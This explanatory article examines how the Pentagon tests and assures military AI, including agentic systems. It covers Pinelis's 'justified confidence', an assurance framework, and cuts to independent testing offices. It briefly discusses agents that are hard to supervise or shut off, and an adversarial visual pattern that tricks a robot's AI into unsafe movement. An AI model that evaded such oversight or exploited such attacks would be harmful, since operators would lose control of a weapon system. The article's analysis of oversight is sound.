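The Pentagon now wants to field AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose which sources to consult and which tools to use. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, but Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that established methods cannot yet support broad claims about how such systems will behave.

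A review of 240 documented testing practices identified eight assumptions that AI agents weaken. Testers assume they can set bounds on a system's behaviour, specify its inputs and know in advance what it will connect to. They expect it to behave repeatably, keep the same objectives and stay similar enough to the tested version for old evidence to remain valid. They also assume that good components will make a good system, and that people can supervise it.

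The invented detector shows how testing each model separately can miss a failure. Suppose an agent uses the detector to decide where to send the next drone. When the detector misses a vehicle at night, the agent treats the road as empty and sends the drone elsewhere, so no later image corrects the mistake. A harness would not reveal this, because it supplies the same footage whatever the detector reports.

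Errors can also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 20 steps without a mistake in only about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰), if its errors were independent and it never recovered from one. Real agents sometimes recover, and their errors are often related, so testers have to measure complete runs instead of multiplying scores for single steps. An agent with a memory is also harder to test because it may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it.

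Pinelis had anticipated part of this in her 2021 plans, which included tests of whole systems, learning systems and emergent behaviour. She also wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life. The tools lagged behind these plans. Elliott said in 2022 that the CDAO's "T&E Factory", its collection of testing software, focused on algorithms, and he presented monitoring after fielding as a new effort with basic questions still open. A CDAO leaflet on the purchasing agreement does not list emergent behaviour or adversarial testing among the services, though the list may be shortened.

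Richard and colleagues recommend making narrower claims that testers can support: defining the missions an agent may undertake, judging its whole sequence of actions, enforcing some limits in software while it runs, and measuring how much repeated runs differ. Some evidence would have to come from use in the field, and it would expire after a set period or a significant change. This is close to Pinelis's continuous testing, but it also requires the people who approve a system to keep renewing their approval.

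The paper leaves human supervision for later work. Pinelis's framework is useful here because it lists specific ways supervision fails, such as complacency and poor handovers, but the list is only a starting point for measuring them.

Testing takes time, and the Pentagon is under orders to move faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth included test and evaluation among the areas where he would treat barriers to AI as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He set up a team that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Pinelis also wanted to avoid slow testing, but by starting earlier and testing more often.

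## From test results to AI assurance

A commander can learn from a test report that a model found 90% of the vehicles in daytime video. The commander still has to decide whether to rely on the model in a particular mission, but did not run the test and may not know how to read its results. To address this problem, the JAIC created the post of chief of AI assurance in January 2022 and appointed Pinelis.

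### One chief for testing and ethics

The post put one person in charge of both Responsible AI and test and evaluation. According to DefenseScoop, JAIC spokeswoman Sarah Flaherty said one goal was to put the Responsible AI principles into practice "through a robust assurance process".

One of the Pentagon's broad ethical principles requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. A tester can test this by making the system misbehave and recording how often operators notice and how long they take to stop it. Without such a trial, nobody knows whether the system complies. Tests can't settle other ethical questions, such as whether a commander should let AI propose targets at all, and an office built around test evidence could easily neglect such questions.

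The post continued after the CDAO absorbed the JAIC. In June 2022, Nextgov's *With New Hires, Pentagon's AI Office Reaches Full Operating Capability* listed Pinelis among the new office's ten leaders and reported that Diane Staheli would head Responsible AI. (The article gives Joe Larson, the head of algorithmic warfare, the same title, apparently by mistake.) Staheli came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she had worked on human-centred AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*.

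The two halves of the job stayed together after Staheli arrived. She filled Alka Patel's old position, and in CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022) she said she had joined the "AI Assurance Directorate". According to AIAA's biography of Pinelis from her time at the CDAO, Pinelis also led the Responsible AI team, so Staheli almost certainly worked under her.

Staheli's team coordinated the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan that assigned tasks to specific offices. In December 2022 she said her team would produce a first working set of tools over the next year, and that she was starting an academic consortium and planning a curriculum. She wanted to measure whether the work had any effect, as well as how many tasks the offices had finished.

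### "Justified confidence"

Pinelis defines AI assurance as producing and presenting evidence that an AI-enabled system meets its requirements and supports its mission ethically, a definition she says is British in origin. Assurance differs from ordinary testing because it includes presenting the evidence. If readers misunderstand a tester's accurate report, the tester has produced evidence but has not provided assurance.

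She prefers to say that assurance should give people "justified confidence" rather than "trust". Someone can trust a machine because a superior recommended it, or because they haven't yet seen it fail. Justified confidence has to rest on evidence, and testers can measure it and calibrate it to match how well the system performs.

The invented vehicle detector from the discussion of testing, which found 90 of 100 vehicles by day and 30 of 50 at night, shows how this could work. A tester could ask analysts how many of the next 100 vehicles they expect it to find. Analysts who answer 90 for night video expect about 30 too many and will probably not search hard enough themselves. Those who answer 50 for daytime video will waste effort repeating work the detector does well. Good training would lower the first group's confidence in the detector and raise the second group's, whereas a campaign to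 "build trust" would have no reason to lower anyone's confidence.

Craig Martell, who headed the CDAO when Pinelis was its assurance chief, explained the idea with his car in an interview published by SecurityWeek. He trusted its adaptive cruise control but had no justified confidence in its lane-keeping, which he called "terrible" and didn't use. A driver can learn how well a feature works over hundreds of ordinary journeys, but a soldier may first see a system fail in combat, so testers have to gather that evidence beforehand.

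Pinelis has not always used her preferred term. In her statement about the new post, she referred to the evidence a soldier needs "to trust a system" and to establishing "trustworthiness". The CDAO's current description of itself includes the line "technology is useless without trust".

### Adding mathematics and reasoning to test scores

In the same statement, Pinelis said assurance let her team go beyond formal test methods. An argument could combine test metrics with "formal mathematical reasoning" and "qualitative logical arguments".

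Metrics alone are not enough, partly because ruling out rare failures takes so many trials. If a system completes n independent trials without a dangerous failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a dangerous failure, in conditions like those in the field. Few test budgets would cover that many, and any later update to the model would weaken the evidence.

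A mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody tested. But *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern machine-learning models typically have no formal theory to guarantee how they will behave. Proofs are more useful for the simpler software around the model, such as a rule that shuts the model off in certain conditions. Qualitative reasoning deals with things that are hard to measure or prove, such as whether a person would be in a position to catch a mistake.

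Here is a short assurance argument for the invented detector, using all three.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | By day, over terrain like that in the test, the detector finds at least 70% of vehicles. It does not run at night. |
| Test evidence | It found 90 of 100 vehicles by day (95% interval 83% to 94%) and 30 of 50 at night (46% to 72%). |
| Mathematical reasoning | A proof shows that the control software shuts the detector off whenever the light reading falls below a set level. |
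| Qualitative reasoning | Analysts keep the full video on screen, so they can still spot a vehicle that the detector misses. |
| Remaining doubt | Nobody has tested it at dusk, over other terrain or against camouflage, and busy analysts may stop checking the video. |

A reviewer should look for the weakest part of the argument, which might be the sample. If the 100 daytime vehicles came from ten videos with ten vehicles each, with the same correlation as in the night example, they would provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval would widen to about 76% to 96%, which is still above the required 70%, so the daytime claim would still be supported.

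The proof assumes that the light sensor works. A sensor stuck on "bright" would let the detector run all night, even though the proof's logic would still be valid. The qualitative step also needs evidence, and a short trial could show whether analysts keep checking the video after several hours of good results.

### A soldier, a buyer and an ally

Pinelis said that a soldier "needs a different set of evidence" from an acquisition official or an international ally. They need different evidence about the detector, for example, because each has a different decision to make.

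An analyst on shift has to decide when to recheck a road that the detector reports as empty. Examples of missed vehicles and a clear on-screen warning whenever the detector is off would be more useful for this than the width of a statistical interval, which helps little.

The acquisition official must decide whether to buy the detector, and needs the requirement, the intervals, the sample size and the cost of retesting after each update. The official also needs to know when the unit operates. If 80% of the vehicles it encounters appear at night, a detector that runs only by day would find about 0.2 × 90% = 18% of the total. The claim in the table would still be true, but the detector would be a poor purchase for that unit.

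An ally might ask whether the test video included its own vehicles and whether the planned use complies with its laws. If it isn't allowed to see the American footage, it could rerun the test on its own video or accept a summary from a tester both countries trust.

This kind of tailoring is legitimate as long as it changes only which evidence is presented and how it is explained. The claim, the known failures and the remaining doubts should be the same in every version.

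### The 2025 framework

Pinelis outlined the idea in her public statement. In April 2025, Kapusta and colleagues published a framework that turned a similar idea into a process. Pinelis did not co-write it, but her former test chief Jonathan Elliott did, as did Shelby Holdren of APL.

The framework defines assurance as grounds for "sufficient confidence" that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Sufficient confidence is high enough for the decision at hand, whereas justified confidence fits the evidence. A commander with no better option could reasonably use a system in which only modest confidence is justified. The framework, which holds that no system is free of risk, allows this if the remaining risks are acceptable.

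The process has three phases:

- In the first, the developers describe the system and its mission, define the claims, and choose the kinds of evidence and the method of review.
- In the second, they test, fix faults and test again, building up the argument until the reviewers accept it.
- The third lasts as long as the system is in use. Its operators monitor performance, investigate incidents, and reassess the system at regular intervals and after major changes.

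Kapusta and colleagues also want to connect reviews that the Pentagon runs separately. In their example, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither notices that a specially designed visual pattern could trick the robot's AI into moving unsafely, so the robot passes both reviews. A single argument about the whole system would give someone a reason to look for that gap. It could also save time, because developers often have to repeat tests or rewrite the same report for different offices.

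The framework's authors say it needs more detail before it can be used in practice, both on its steps and on how those steps fit existing policies. They leave templates, guides and worked examples to future work.

### Persuasion and conflicts of interest

An argument tailored to its audience can also persuade people of more than the evidence supports. A vendor could give the buyer only the detector's pooled result, which would be correct but would hide the detector's weakness at night. Qualitative reasoning adds to this danger because it can sound plausible and, unlike a test score, has no threshold to meet.

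An argument like that fails by Pinelis's own standard. She called for "evidence-based arguments", and the evidence doesn't justify a buyer's confidence that the detector works at night. But her standard doesn't make anyone responsible for catching arguments that fail it.

Kapusta and colleagues offer more protection. They want everyone from testers and operators to senior officials to be able to see how the developers justified each claim and which data they used. Agreeing on the claims and the kinds of evidence in advance also makes it harder to change the question after a disappointing result. If the vendor had to report day and night results separately from the start, the pooled figure would not hide much.

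The framework is weaker on conflicts of interest. It leaves developers to set the criteria others use to express confidence in the system, without setting minimum performance or assigning roles. This flexibility makes sense because a spare-parts forecaster and a weapon should not have to meet the same threshold. But a programme office under pressure to deliver could choose easy criteria and friendly reviewers.

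The definition of an "assured" system adds to this problem. A system counts as assured when the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the main claim and accept the argument for it. If these reviewers reject the argument, the developers keep revising until the reviewers accept it. That is sensible when each round fixes a real fault, but after several rounds developers may also learn which phrases satisfy the reviewers, much as they can overfit a model to a test by checking its score too often.

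As with the tests themselves, the best remedy is an outside reviewer who also sees the unfavourable results and can withhold approval. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation already judges tests of major weapons independently.

### Her views since leaving the Pentagon

Pinelis has continued to work on assurance at APL. According to CSIS, she leads the development there of assurance products and of standards for testing the Pentagon's AI systems. In August 2023, according to Metacast, she gave the podcast ChinaTalk an hour-long interview titled *How Can the Pentagon Trust AI?* ChinaTalk lists its subjects as the Pentagon's thinking on deploying AI and the difficulties of building assurance.

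At TechNet Emergence, a technology conference held on July 15 and 16, 2025 (CSIAC, *TechNet Emergence 2025*), Pinelis said on a panel that the government should enforce a set of testing policies for AI, according to AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*. She wanted developers to test early, so that they could fix mistakes before building on them, and to test often and repeatably.

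She also called for the infrastructure to do it, including "live, virtual and constructive" simulations and places to store test data. In military usage, live simulations have real people operating real equipment, virtual ones put real people in simulators, and constructive ones simulate both the people and the equipment. A mix of the three would let testers run many trials on a computer and save expensive field trials for checking whether the simulations were right.

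This is mostly what she had recommended at the JAIC. She sees early testing as a way to avoid both delay and the opposite risk of fielding a system with undetected faults. The more specific demand is for enforcement, because a policy of early testing has little effect if programme managers can ignore it.

Another panelist, Missy Cummings of George Mason University, went much further, calling putting generative AI inside a weapon "the dumbest idea I have ever heard." She warned that it would kill people, especially now that the Pentagon had cut its testing office. AFCEA's report attributes no view on generative AI to Pinelis. In her reported remarks, Pinelis discusses how to test and says little about China or whether the Pentagon chose the right ethical principles. She appears to have said nothing publicly about superintelligence or loss of control over AI.

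### The assurance and testing offices in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, the Pentagon seems to have again separated assurance from Responsible AI, the two halves of Pinelis's old job. An organisation chart dated February 13 (CDAO, 2025) places assurance under the deputy for acquisition and Responsible AI apparently under the deputy for policy. Moving assurance under acquisition put it close to the people who buy AI, where it can influence contracts, but also under a manager whose success depends on buying things.

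In August 2025, the deputy secretary of defense moved the CDAO under the research and engineering chief and presented the move in a memo as a way to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). DefenseScoop reported that the office also eliminated its technology directorate and lost many senior and technical staff, though a CDAO official said closing the directorate had "minimal mission impact".

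Two people who helped write the framework and had led assurance at the CDAO now work on getting AI to users. Jonathan Elliott directs the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which leads the adoption of the most advanced commercial models, according to the CDAO's profile of him. David Jin, who left assurance for GenAI.mil, is now an acting deputy chief of the office, according to his CDAO biography. They may have taken good testing habits with them, but assurance lost two experienced people.

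The office in charge of Responsible AI is also short of people. It had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), an article about a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In that report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department. Three people could look closely at only a fraction of them. GAO recommended that the CDAO deal with the staffing problem and define roles in the forum where officials resolve Responsible AI issues.

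The independent testing office has changed even more. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials said the Pentagon risked losing critical independent oversight.

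The cuts also ended IDA's work for the office, as CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported. Pinelis's team had once provided this kind of support. IDA also managed the office's central store of test data, and staff lost access to it for about two months, according to an August 2026 letter from lawmakers released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

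GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then partly recovered to 45 by January 2026. (The lawmakers' letter gives the starting figure as 126, which doesn't match GAO's table.) The group that assesses cyber security had nine of its former ten posts, but the one for land warfare had only five of its former 19. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributed that to several factors.

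GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The lawmakers quoted GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Congress has since required the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and the lawmakers argue that he is not meeting that requirement.

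They also complained that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. Those reports let people outside the Pentagon compare a programme's claims about a weapon with an independent account of its tests.
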